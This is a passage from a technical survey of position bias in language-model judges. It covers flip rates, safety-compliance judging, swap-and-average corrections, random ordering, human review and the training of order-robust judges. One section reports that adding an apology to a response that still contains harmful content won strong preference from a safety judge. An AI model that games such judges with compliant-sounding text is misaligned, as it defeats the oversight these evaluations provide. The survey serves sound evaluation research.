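| GPT-4o | −15 | 0 | 3.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −16 | −1 | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | −23 | +1 | 1.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −29 | −11 | 0.9% |

Reruns moved win rates by less than one point, so noise can't explain the large shifts. Position bias therefore affects safety verdicts, even when the judge is allowed to call a tie. The shift is roughly twice the net slot preference, so Claude 3 Haiku's net preference is about 0.15 toward the second slot. The study does not give flip rates.

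Position bias in general-quality comparisons would have been a poor predictor of these results. Claude 3 Sonnet favors the second slot, as it did on MT-Bench, but only half as strongly. GPT-4o slightly favored the first slot on MT-Bench but favors the second in this test. The prompts and responses also differed, so the change of criterion may not be the cause. The safety prompt included two worked examples, a tie and a win for the response in the second slot, which might have contributed to seven of the 11 judges favoring that slot.

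Identical copies are the extreme case of equal compliance. As in the earlier tests with identical responses, most judges showed little preference between the copies, including several that shifted a lot when the responses differed. Llama 3 8B and Command R instead showed strong preferences between identical copies and shifted little or not at all when the responses differed.

A further experiment shows a false preference that persists when the order of the responses is swapped. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added an apology to the start of a response, saying that the chatbot could not answer, and left the rest unchanged, including any harmful content. GPT-4 Turbo favored the version with the apology by 97 points, averaged over both orders. A judge applying a policy might likewise reward a response that only sounds compliant, and swapping the order would not reveal the error.

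The human annotators had a detailed rubric defining safety, but the judges saw only the question and the two examples. The judges were also told to call a tie if the responses were equally safe, while the annotators were encouraged to pick the higher-quality one. Each judge matched the human majority on only 62% to 71% of pairs, and these differences may account for some of the disagreement.

### The same pairs under different questions

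Asking several questions about the same pair is a cleaner way to test whether the criterion matters. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, September 2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, placed the same ad at different points in the same answer. Eight judges compared two placements at a time, answering six questions about each pair in a single reply, and then compared them again in the opposite order. The table covers ads labelled "Sponsored" and shows, for four of the questions, the share of verdicts that changed after the swap, including changes between a winner and a tie.

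| Judge | Overall preference | Appropriateness | Helpfulness of the answer | Likelier to click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13.1% | 18.0% | 14.0% | 51.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 14.6% | 14.2% | 28.4% | 46.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 18.3% | 23.5% | 25.3% | 43.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.1% | 25.3% | 40.3% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.1% | 27.1% | 25.9% | 38.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 35.6% | 33.4% | 31.7% |
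| Mistral Large 3 | 33.0% | 32.2% | 36.8% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.6% | 38.2% | 47.5% | 47.3% |

The appropriateness question is the closest to a policy, because judges choose which version is more trustworthy, more transparent and less pushy. For every judge, the rate on this question is within about five points of the rate for overall preference. This is modest evidence that order effects in judgments of general quality can carry over to judgments about a norm of behavior, at least when the pairs stay the same.

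Of the other two questions, the one on helpfulness concerns only the part of the answer outside the ad, which was the same in both versions, so a tie would often have been reasonable. Judges were told to call a tie when the difference was minor or unclear, but Claude Opus 4.6 still changed 40.3% of its verdicts. The click question asks which ad the judge would choose if it had to click one. Five of the eight judges changed their verdicts most often on this question, and GPT-5.4 changed 51.6%, about what guessing without ties would produce.

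Each order ran once, so these rates include sampling noise. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6's rates are far above its rates on MT-Bench and JudgeBench, which were below 4%. A judge that rarely flips on a general benchmark can flip often when the responses are almost alike.

Kassis, also in September 2026, found that the question judges were asked affected their consistency, but not always in the same direction. Four judges decided which of two answers gave better advice and which better reflected a named expert's way of thinking. On open-ended requests, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the same verdict in both orders on 35% of pairs for quality and 71% for resemblance to the expert. On engineering tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra Pro did so on 72% for quality and 54% for resemblance. The samples were small, with 112 pairs in the main test of resemblance, and the two questions may not have covered exactly the same pairs.

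The two judges most consistent on the expert question also favored answers written from a model's memory of the expert over answers based on the expert's published work. Kassis suggests that such judges may be matching answers to a stereotype, though the study does not establish this. Judges of policy compliance could be equally consistent if they matched responses to a stereotype of a compliant response, such as one that opens with an apology.

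### When the policy itself is unclear

How a reader interprets the policy can change which of the four cases a pair belongs to. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes a Claude Haiku judge that marked most responses in one category as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give advice in regulated domains. On that view, the referring and diagnosing responses both violate the norm, so the pair has no obvious winner.

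Zhang and colleagues found similar differences among judges that were given the whole Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each checked 5,000 responses, one at a time. Claude flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, and the other two each flagged about 36%. The three judges had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In one example, Claude accepted an educational answer to a user who asked how a bank assesses loans, but o3 found a violation because the answer had no disclaimer about financial advice.

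Some requests put two rules in conflict. Zhang and colleagues describe requests for information that could be risky but also has legitimate research uses. Answering conflicts with the safety rules, but refusing conflicts with the instruction to assume good intentions.

Disagreement between judges is not evidence of position bias, because Claude and o3 could each apply their own reading of the policy consistently and never change a verdict after a swap. Ambiguity leads to flips only if it leaves an individual judge undecided. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* comes closer to measuring that because it compares each judge with itself. Rewording a policy without changing its meaning altered up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the noise between reruns, and between 18% and 43% of all the changes were on unambiguous items. Making the policy more lenient changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always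 in the expected direction, which shows that the judges were using the policy.

More detailed rules can reduce the ambiguity. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) compared paragraph-length definitions of harassment, hate speech and nonviolent crime with much longer documents that rule on borderline cases (over 300 lines for harassment). The long versions cut disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57. With them, the stronger models disagreed on fewer than 3 in 1,000 conversations. Harmful content was rare in these conversations, so most were easy to label. GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with other models about ten times as often as the stronger models did, so a weak judge may not benefit much from a long policy.

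Berlin and Swanda's judges labeled one conversation at a time. When a judge compares two responses, clearer rules should help most if only one response violates them. If both comply, clearer rules can't determine a winner, but they may make the tie more obvious.

### A test of the policy's effect

Testing whether a policy changes position bias requires the same pairs with and without it. A developer could write 400 pairs, 100 for each of the four cases. People would grade every response separately against each part of the policy before any judge compared the pairs, and would set aside pairs whose grading they disputed. Each judge would then see every pair in both orders, five times per order, under three prompts:

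- **No policy:** the judge picks the better response.
- **Unrelated text:** the judge picks the better response after reading an irrelevant document as long as the policy.
- **Policy:** the judge picks the response that follows the policy better.

The second prompt shows whether extra text alone changes the order effect. Comparing it with the third shows the effect of the new criterion. The design takes 12,000 judgments from each judge. For the pairs with conflicting rules, extra runs could reverse the priority clause, which should reverse the winner in both slots. Other runs could allow ties to show how many preferences exist only because the judge had to choose.

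The developer also needs to control the order of the rules. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested prompts that list several criteria for scoring a text, and found that a criterion's place in the list affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. The developer should vary the order of the rules across pairs, but keep it the same when swapping the two responses to a given request.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, used a similar design to predict which verdicts from a panel of judges are wrong. They swapped the order of the responses and changed the rubric, with one stricter version and one evidence-first version. Their 12,570 judgments on LLMBar's 419 pairs work out to six per pair for each of five judges, which is consistent with two orders under three rubrics. Their statistical model separates the effects of the pair, the judge and the condition, but each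 condition changes the log-odds by the same amount for every pair. A test of policies would need a separate effect for each of the four cases.

A policy could lower the flip rate by widening the content margin or by weakening the slot advantage, so the developer should estimate the two separately. With 100 pairs, the change in net slot preference between two prompts would have a standard error of at most about 0.02 from sampling noise.

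A clear policy should reduce flips when only one response violates it, but could increase them when both comply. An average over all 400 pairs might then show no change.

An easier first step would be to reuse Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's 2,303 pairs and give the judges the same rubric the human annotators had.

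## Judging both orders and averaging

A developer can remove much of the order effect by having the judge compare every pair twice, once in each order, and averaging its preference for each response. This correction, called swap-and-average, doubles the number of calls to the judge. It uses only the judge's output, whereas PINE requires access to the model's internal computation.

### The procedure

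For a request with responses A and B, the steps are:

1. Put A in the first slot and B in the second. Record the probability $f_1$ that the judge gives to the first slot.
2. Swap the two responses and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. Record the first slot's probability again, as $f_2$.
3. Convert both numbers into probabilities for A. A was in the first slot in the first run, so $p_1=f_1$. It was in the second slot in the second run, so $p_2=1-f_2$.
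4. Store $(p_1+p_2)/2$ as the soft label for A, and one minus that for B.

A mistake in step 3 can go unnoticed because the result still looks like a reasonable label. In the medical example, the judge gave the first slot 0.75 when it held the referring response and 0.60 when it held the other response. The referring response therefore got 0.75 and 0.40, which average 0.575. Averaging the two slot probabilities without converting them gives 0.675. That number measures only how far the judge favors the first slot on this pair, but it looks like a stronger win for the referring response.

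The option letters stay with the slots when the responses are swapped. If "(A)" always marks the first slot, a preference for that letter adds to the preference for the first slot, and averaging over both orders cancels both.

Lee and colleagues labeled their training data by averaging the judge's preferences across both orders, then trained a reward model on these soft labels. A judge that reports only a winner gives less information, because averaging one run in each order can produce only 0, 0.5 or 1.

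### What the average recovers

In the log-odds model, A's log-odds are $d+b$ when it is first and $d-b$ when it is second. Their average is $d$, so averaging the log-odds removes the slot advantage exactly, but averaging the probabilities does not.

If the content margin is $d=0.4$ and the slot advantage is $b=1$, A wins with probability $\sigma(1.4)=0.80$ when first and $\sigma(-0.6)=0.35$ when second. The mean of these probabilities is 0.58, whereas A's probability of winning without any slot advantage would be $\sigma(0.4)=0.60$. Averaging the log-odds, 1.4 and −0.6, gives exactly 0.4, the content margin.

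Cai and colleagues prove that this shrinkage is general. With $u=\tanh(d/2)$ and $t=\tanh(b/2)$, the mean probability $\bar p$ satisfies

$$\bar p-\tfrac12=\left(\sigma(d)-\tfrac12\right)\frac{1-t^2}{1-u^2t^2}.$$

The fraction is always positive, and it is below one whenever there is a slot advantage and neither response is certain to win. The mean therefore moves toward one half but never crosses it, so the winner stays the same. In the example, the fraction is 0.79, so the mean is 0.078 away from one half instead of 0.099.

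A reward model trained on soft labels learns the score gap that each label implies, so its score gaps shrink too. The table still uses $b=1$.

| Content margin $d$ | Probability without slot advantage | Mean over both orders | Score gap implied by the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 3.58 |

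The averaged labels imply that A beats B by 0.80, B beats C by 0.80, and A beats C by 1.67. No set of three scores can match all of these gaps, because the first two add up to 1.60. Cai and colleagues prove that this happens for nearly any set of scores, but they also note that the error can be small, as it is here (0.07).

The shrinkage is larger when the judge is more strongly biased. If the position effects that *BayesJudge* estimated are in log-odds, averaging shrinks the score gap of a near tie by about 0.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 8% for GPT-4o-mini and 68% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A dataset that mixes labels from several judges would then record different score gaps for the same difference in content.

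Averaging log-odds avoids this but is sensitive to extreme probabilities. Suppose a judge gives A 0.99 in one order and 0.30 in the other. Averaging the log-odds gives a probability of 0.87. If the 0.99 were 0.999, the result would rise to 0.95, while the plain mean would stay at about 0.65. Judges that reason in writing often produce probabilities this close to 1, and the difference between 0.99 and 0.999 may mean little. The plain mean is safer for such judges. The log-odds average is more accurate for a judge that answers directly with moderate probabilities, provided $b$ is constant within each pair.

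### When the slot advantage depends on the response

Averaging the two orders works even when the slot advantage differs from pair to pair, because the advantage cancels within each pair. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of 12 judges, the preference for the first slot was strongest when judges compared relevance and weakest when they compared naturalness. Subtracting one fixed correction per judge would not account for such differences.

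Cancellation fails if the advantage depends on which of the two responses comes first. Write $b_A$ for the first slot's advantage when A occupies it, and $b_B$ for its advantage when B does. A's log-odds are then $d+b_A$ and $d-b_B$, and their average is

$$d+\frac{b_A-b_B}{2}.$$

Suppose $d$ is still 0.4, but $b_A$ is 0.2 and $b_B$ is 1.8. The first slot's average advantage is 1, as before. A wins with probability 0.65 when first and 0.20 when second. The mean is 0.42, so B is now wrongly labeled the winner. Averaging the log-odds instead gives −0.4, which also makes B the winner.

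This could happen in the medical example if a confident diagnosis impresses the judge more when it comes first, perhaps because the judge then treats the other response's advice to ask a pharmacist as evasive. The developer couldn't detect this from the two verdicts, because a judge with a margin of −0.4 and an ordinary slot advantage of 1 would produce the same probabilities, 0.65 and 0.20. Two measurements cannot determine three unknowns, so the developer needs outside evidence, such as pairs that people have already labeled.

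*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that showing a pair in both orders identifies the position effect, but that comparisons alone cannot separate a bias toward some feature of a response from the response's quality. Any correction for such a bias therefore depends on the statistical model's assumptions.

Length is one such feature. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, while people chose it in 60.2% of the same comparisons. For overall quality, judges and people differed by 0.2 points when the lengths were within 25% of each other, but by 9.1 points when one response was at least twice as long. Swapping the responses doesn't change their lengths, so averaging leaves this preference in the label. Swapping also doesn't change the order of the rules, so averaging doesn't remove the rule-order effect that *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* measured.

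### Putting the responses in random order

Another correction, which takes half as many judge calls, is to judge each pair once in an order chosen by coin flip. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives a short program that shuffles the two responses, asks the judge for a winner, and converts the verdict back to the original names if the responses were swapped. But the program returns the verdict without the order, so a developer who copied it would not have the record needed to check whether the judge favors one position.

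For the pair with $d=0.4$ and $b=1$, the different designs give these labels for A:

| Design | Calls | Soft label | Winner recorded as a hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always first | 1 | 0.80 | A |
| A always second | 1 | 0.35 | B |
| Random order | 1 | 0.80 or 0.35 | A or B, by coin flip |
| Both orders, mean probability | 2 | 0.58 | A |
| Both orders, mean log-odds | 2 | 0.60 | A |

Choosing the order at random gives an average of 0.58, the same as averaging the probabilities from both orders. The individual label is still 0.22 too high or too low, and if the developer stores only the winner, the random order determines which response wins. These errors cancel across many pairs. If every pair had the same slot effect, the random choice of order would add a standard error of about 2 percentage points to a win rate over 100 pairs, and 0.2 points over 10,000.

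Zheng and colleagues describe random order as the more aggressive approach, effective "at a large scale", and ran both orders in their own experiments.

Random order can nevertheless be the better use of a fixed budget if the aim is an overall win rate. With 2,000 calls, a developer can judge 1,000 pairs in both orders or 2,000 pairs in random order. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the averaged labels across pairs, and let $\delta$ be the distance by which order moves each label up or down. Sampling noise adds equally to both designs, and the remaining variance of the estimated win rate is

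$$\frac{\tau^2}{1000}\ \text{(both orders)},\qquad \frac{\tau^2+\delta^2}{2000}\ \text{(random order)}.$$

Random order is more precise whenever $\delta$ is smaller than $\tau$, because judging extra pairs improves precision more than judging the same pairs in a second order. For individual training labels, the second order is more valuable, because judging both orders is the only way to find out which verdicts depend on order.

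Judging both orders is worthwhile even when the average lean toward one slot is small. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose the response in the first slot in both orders on 15.0% of comparisons and the response in the second slot in both orders on 4.2%. On average, they kept their verdict after a swap in only 64.8% of comparisons. Randomizing the order would balance the lean toward the first slot, but more than a third of the verdicts would still depend on which order the developer happened to use.

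With more than two responses, running every order quickly becomes impractical, since five responses have 120 possible orders. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* measured the effect of position in 15,000 rankings of five responses. If position had no effect, the response in each position would rank first 20% of the time. The actual rates ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%, so the paper shuffled the responses for each ranking.

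If the developer records the order, a statistical model can estimate the slot advantage and remove it without judging every pair twice. Cai and colleagues tested this with five order-sensitive judges on three sets of human preferences. They compared balanced data with data in which only 5% of comparisons appeared in the opposite order. A model that ignored order predicted human choices markedly worse on the one-sided data, while the models that included it stayed stable, even after the researchers added eight artificial judges that responded only to position. This method assumes one slot advantage per judge, so it is better suited to ranking whole models than to labeling individual pairs.

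Repeating a comparison in the same order does not remove position bias. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a study of video editing, used language models to compare edits made by people with edits made by AI. The judges favored whichever video came first, and repeated runs in the same order agreed closely with each other. The study averaged both orders for its main result, in which the AI edits won 62.1% of comparisons. But when it compared the judge with human raters on 540 examples, it always put the human edit first and took the majority of three runs, which reduces sampling noise but not position bias.

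### Evidence first, both orders and human review

Wang and colleagues tested how much judging both orders improves accuracy, alone and with other corrections. They used the 80 questions that Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT had both answered. Three of the researchers compared the answers independently, in random order, and recorded a win, tie or loss. The majority opinion served as the correct verdict.

The original prompt asked for the scores first and the explanation afterward. Its instruction to ignore order had not prevented high flip rates. Wang and colleagues then made four changes:

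- **Evidence first.** The judge writes its explanation before the scores. A language model produces text from left to right, so an explanation that comes after a score cannot influence it.
- **Repeated samples.** The judge does this three or six times at temperature 1, and the researchers average the scores.
- **Both orders.** The judge scores the pair three times in each order, and the researchers average all six scores for each answer.
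- **Human review.** People decide the 20% of cases on which the six verdicts are most divided.

To choose cases for review, the researchers calculated the entropy of the six verdicts. If $q_v$ is the share of verdicts for each outcome $v$ (win, tie or loss), the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_v q_v\log q_v.$$

The entropy of the six verdicts is zero when they all agree, 0.69 when they split evenly between a win and a loss, and 1.10 when they split evenly among all three outcomes.

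| Method | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 cost | ChatGPT accuracy | ChatGPT cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 52.7% | $2.00 | 44.4% | $0.10 |
| Evidence first, one sample | 56.5% | $2.00 | 52.6% | $0.10 |
| Evidence first, three samples | 58.7% | $3.19 | 53.2% | $0.17 |
| Evidence first, six samples | 60.9% | $6.38 | 55.6% | $0.34 |
| Evidence first, three samples in each order | 62.5% | $6.38 | 58.7% | $0.34 |
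| The same, with human review of 20% | 73.8% | $23.10 | 71.3% | $18.30 |

For the methods that used only one order, the researchers randomized the order and averaged the accuracy over 100 repetitions. The two methods with six samples cost the same, so comparing them is the fairest test of adding the second order. Using both orders raised accuracy by 1.6 points for GPT-4 and 3.1 points for ChatGPT. With 80 questions, those gains amount to about one question for GPT-4 and two or three for ChatGPT, so the experiment is too small to establish the size of the gain. Asking for evidence first raised accuracy by 3.8 points for GPT-4 and 8.2 points for ChatGPT, at no extra cost.

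Asking the judge to write its evidence before its verdict also made the verdicts less dependent on order. With three samples, ChatGPT's flip rate fell from 82.5% to 35.0%. When it named a winner instead of giving scores, the same change reduced flips only from 50.0% to 42.5%. But written reasoning can also make large changes after a swap more common, as it did in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, so developers should measure its effect on their own judge.

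Human review produced the largest gain, but part of it comes from the scoring. Wang and colleagues used the reviewers' majority opinion as the correct answer, so every reviewed case counted as correct. The accuracy figures imply that review raised the number of correct answers from 50 to 59, so GPT-4 had been wrong on 9 of the 16 reviewed cases. Reviewing 16 cases at random would have corrected about 6 on average, fewer than selecting them by entropy did. In their separate test with ChatGPT, selecting by entropy also beat both random selection and entropy calculated from six runs in one order.

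The review also missed most of GPT-4's errors. GPT-4 was wrong on 21 of the 64 cases that people did not review. Low entropy means only that the verdicts agree, so a judge that makes the same mistake in all six runs will not trigger a review.

With human review, the judges matched the human average of 71.7%, the rate at which one annotator agreed with the majority. Wang and colleagues report a saving of up to 39%, comparing $18.30 for ChatGPT with review to $30 for one person labeling all 80 questions. Nearly all of the $18.30 is for human time, and the amount is consistent with three people each reviewing 16 questions. Having three people label all 80 would have cost $90.

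### Instructions and worked examples

Zheng and colleagues tested a shorter prompt that left out the warning about position bias and the request for an explanation. Consistency fell by 2.5 points for GPT-4, about 7 points for GPT-3.5 and about 1 point for Claude-v1. The two instructions together made at most a modest difference, and the test does not separate their effects. A warning is short enough to be worth keeping, but it does not replace judging the responses in both orders.

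Worked examples had a larger effect. Zheng and colleagues added three to the prompt: one in which the first answer was better, one in which the second was better, and one in which the two tied. GPT-4 wrote the judgments in these examples.

| Judge | Consistent without examples | Consistent with examples | Favors first slot, without and with | Favors second slot, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
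| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 63.7% | 75.0%, 21.2% | 0.0%, 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 55.0% | 50.0%, 16.2% | 1.2%, 28.7% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 77.5% | 30.0%, 10.0% | 5.0%, 12.5% |

GPT-4's bias toward the first slot almost disappeared, although 22.5% of its verdicts still changed when the order was swapped. The examples changed the size of GPT-3.5's bias and reversed its direction, from favoring the first slot to favoring the second. Different examples might have had a different effect.

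Zheng and colleagues warn that high consistency may not mean high accuracy. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often with examples in its prompt as without them. More ties could explain part of the gain in consistency, since one example showed a tie and the answers in this test were very similar, but the published figures do not separate ties from wins. The longer prompt also made each call four times as expensive. Judging both orders costs only twice as much, and it puts each response in each position once, whichever position the judge favors.

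### Training judges to ignore order

Developers can also train a judge so that order affects it less. Zheng and colleagues tried this in 2023 with Vicuna-13B, which before training gave consistent verdicts on at most 16.2% of pairs. They fine-tuned it on 20,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, and had it directly choose the first answer, the second answer or a tie. Consistency rose to 65.0%. Some of this gain came from fixing the output format, because the original model had failed to give a usable verdict on 22.5% to 78.8% of pairs, depending on the prompt.

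More recently, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama judges in *J1*. Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several outputs for each prompt and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average reward. They built 22,000 pairs of responses in which the better one was known. The worse response was a model's answer to a distorted version of the request for ordinary chat requests, and a wrong solution for math problems. In one version of the training, the judge earned a reward only if it picked the right response in both orders.

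The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter judge on PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 pairs with checkable answers.

| Training | Flip rate | Accuracy, averaged over both orders | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 54.4% | 30.2% |
| Each pair in one random order | 36.7% | 58.0% | 38.3% |
| Each pair in both orders | 36.8% | 58.8% | 39.1% |
| Both orders, reward only if right in both | 28.7% | 58.3% | 43.9% |

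Adding the second order to the training data did not reduce flips on this test, though it reduced them from 32.9% to 27.7% on the much smaller JudgeBench. *J4R* (2025) suggests that when the two orders are separate training examples, the model gets no signal that they belong together. Its training method instead treats the two orders as equivalent starting points for the same task. Whitehouse and colleagues linked the orders through the reward, which cut the flip rate by about eight points.

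Average accuracy, however, did not improve. If a judge flips less often but is no more accurate, the pairs that stop flipping must split about evenly between right and wrong verdicts. Before this training, averaging the two orders would have marked those pairs as uncertain. Afterward, the judge gives the same wrong verdict in both orders for about half of them, and a swap test can't detect the error.

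The last column of the table shows a common measure called consistent accuracy in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025). That paper describes testing both orders as standard practice when evaluating judges. Guessing scores 25% on this measure, and a judge's score rises when it flips less often, even if it is no more accurate. Using this measure also affects how pairwise judges compare with judges that score one response at a time. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a judge of the second kind on the same pairs. It was right on 53.8% of PPE Correctness and gave equal scores on 9.4%. Counting each tie as half right gives 58.5%, almost exactly the average accuracy of the pairwise judges.

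*MJ1* (2026) applies a similar reward to a judge that compares responses about images. The researchers sample 32 outputs for each training example and copy each one, swapping the responses and every mention of them in the judge's written analysis. Because the copy otherwise keeps the original analysis, the reward mainly tests whether the final scores follow from it. The judge could still earn the reward even if it would have written a different analysis after seeing the responses in the other order.

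In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) train a judge in three stages, starting from the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the judge to follow a written rubric. DPO then trains it to prefer good judgments over biased ones, using examples in which the researchers varied the order, length and format of the answers. Finally, GRPO rewards the judge when its verdict from comparing two answers is consistent with the scores it gives each one separately. To test each stage, the researchers left it out and measured how often the judge agreed with the reference verdicts.

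| Version | PandaLM | JudgeLM | FairJudge-Benchmark-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.6% | 73.8% | 66.4% |
| Without supervised fine-tuning | 74.1% | 76.3% | 68.6% |
| Without DPO | 75.7% | 77.6% | 68.2% |
| Without GRPO | 74.5% | 76.8% | 68.9% |
| All three stages | 76.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% |

The full training gave the best agreement on all three tests, including PandaLM, which has human labels. Leaving out DPO, the stage meant to remove bias, lowered agreement by 1.1 to 3.4 points. But Yang and colleagues report no flip rates, so these results do not show how much the training reduced position bias. Their consistency score, which rose from 60.6% to 65.5%, compares separate scores with pairwise verdicts without swapping the order of the responses.

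DPO could also have improved agreement by teaching FairJudge to imitate a stronger model, since the preferred judgments came from that model and the rejected ones from a weaker judge. Running each version of FairJudge in both orders on the same pairs would show whether order sensitivity fell too.

A judge of policy compliance would need different training data. The reward in *J1* requires a correct winner, but a pair in which both responses comply has no correct winner. FairJudge can declare a tie, but ties made up only 3.9% of the comparisons that Yang and colleagues sampled for its training data. Pairs in which both responses comply are likely to be far more common.

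## What to do when the two orders disagree

If a judge picks a different winner in each order, the developer has to decide what goes into the training dataset. They can record a tie, discard the pair, store the averaged probability as a soft label, run the judge more times or ask a person. The best choice depends on why the verdicts disagree.

### Five treatments of the same verdicts

Suppose people have already graded the responses in six pairs against the medical rule. Pair 4 is the earlier example, and the judge has the same slot advantage as before, $b=0.75$.

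| Pair | What people found | A's probability when first | A's probability when second | Winner in each order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only B breaks the rule | 0.94 | 0.78 | A, A |
| 2 | Only B breaks the rule | 0.85 | 0.56 | A, A |
| 3 | Only A breaks the rule | 0.22 | 0.06 | B, B |
| 4 | Only B breaks the rule | 0.75 | 0.40 | A, B |
| 5 | Both comply | 0.68 | 0.32 | A, B |
| 6 | Unclear: A says such pain is often muscular, which may or may not count as a diagnosis | 0.60 | 0.25 | A, B |

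The next table shows what each treatment puts in the dataset. For "more runs", the judge samples ten verdicts in each order on every disputed pair, and the majority decides.

| Pair | Tie | Discard | Soft label for A | More runs | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 0.86 | A | A |
| 2 | A | A | 0.71 | A | A |
| 3 | B | B | 0.14 | B | B |
| 4 | Tie | Nothing | 0.58 | Probably A | A |
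| 5 | Tie | Nothing | 0.50 | A or B by chance | Tie |
| 6 | Tie | Nothing | 0.43 | Probably B | A question about the rule |

Recording a tie is right only for pair 5. In pair 4, it hides a violation. Model rankings often count a tie as half a win for each side, as *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) does.

The soft labels keep all six pairs, and pair 4's label still favors the right response. A reward model trained on that label would learn a small score gap of about 0.3. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) recommends asking in both orders when using typed decision models, an alternative to language-model judges. All eight typed models it tested had a position bias, but none of its 2026 language-model judges did. On other tasks, such as comparing advertisements, recent language models still often change their verdict when the order is swapped.

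If the judge reports only a winner, every disputed pair gets 0.5, and the soft label adds nothing to a tie. A graded verdict keeps more. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses five steps, from +2 when the response in the first slot is much better to −2 when it is much worse. Let $v_1$ be the verdict with A first and $v_2$ the verdict with B first. Then

$$\text{content preference for A}=\frac{v_1-v_2}{2},\qquad \text{slot preference}=\frac{v_1+v_2}{2}.$$

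If response A is rated much better (+2) when it comes first, and response B is rated slightly better (+1) when it comes first, the winner flips, but A is still half a step ahead on average. This average assumes that the steps on the scale are equally large, and it can be wrong near the ends of the scale.

More runs help only with sampling noise. On pair 4, the majority of 20 verdicts is right about 69% of the time and wrong about 17%, and the verdicts split evenly the rest of the time. With 100 runs in each order, the majority would be right about 99% of the time. On pair 5, the 20 verdicts produce a majority about four times in five, although there is no right answer. If the judge always reports its more probable option, the votes on all three disputed pairs stay evenly split no matter how many runs there are. Denney and DiGiuseppe replayed 493 identical requests and found that the probabilities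 moved by only 0.012 on average, so rerunning their judge would settle very few of its flips.

Adding different judges helps less than you might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges' errors overlapped so much that their votes were worth about two independent ones. The majority was right on 92.7% of RewardBench, while the best single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right on 95.5%. Even splits also need a tie-breaking rule. The same paper found that the order in which software stored the labels had unintentionally decided exact ties in ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels per item.

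A person can judge pairs 4 and 5 correctly and can also point out that the rule behind pair 6 needs rewriting, which a label can't record. In the test by Wang and colleagues, having people review the most divided cases brought the largest gain, though it made up most of the cost.

### Disagreement is not always a tie

The responses are equally compliant in only one of the three disputed pairs, though all three look the same in a table of winners. In pair 4 the judge is too weak to recognize a clear violation, and in pair 6 the rule is ambiguous. Labeling all three as ties is an interpretation of the verdicts, and it is wrong or at least premature for pairs 4 and 6.

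Judges usually recognize identical responses. In *The Format is the Filter*, DeepSeek called a tie on them 95.8% of the time and Qwen 99.6%, yet both favored the second slot by about a third of a step when the responses differed. Judges may also call too few ties between different responses. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn queries and often picked a winner where people saw none. With a judge like that, most ties in a dataset would come from the developer's rule for handling disagreements between the two orders.

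Even when a judge or a person declares a tie, the two responses may not be equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) studied three datasets in which people compared anonymous models and declared a tie in 30–40% of cases. Rating systems normally treat a tie as evidence that the two models are about equally good, but ratings updated without the ties predicted later outcomes 1–3% better.

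Other ties come from a coarse scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored each response on its own from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 66.5% of pairs tied. On 3,662 tied pairs where one response was known to be better, GPT-5 picked a winner 97.9% of the time when asked to compare the two directly, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

A developer can partly tell the causes apart with a few extra model calls. If a stronger judge picks the same response in both orders, the first judge was probably too weak. If a harmless rewording of the rule changes the winner, the rule is probably ambiguous. If grading each response separately shows that both satisfy every part of the rule, the most likely explanation is a tie. None of these checks is conclusive, so it makes sense for people to review a sample of the disputed pairs before choosing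 one treatment for all of them.

### What discarding leaves behind

Developers commonly discard close pairs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, note that the developers of Llama 3 dropped pairs with similar responses before DPO, and the developers of Qwen2 used only the responses their reward model scored highest and lowest.

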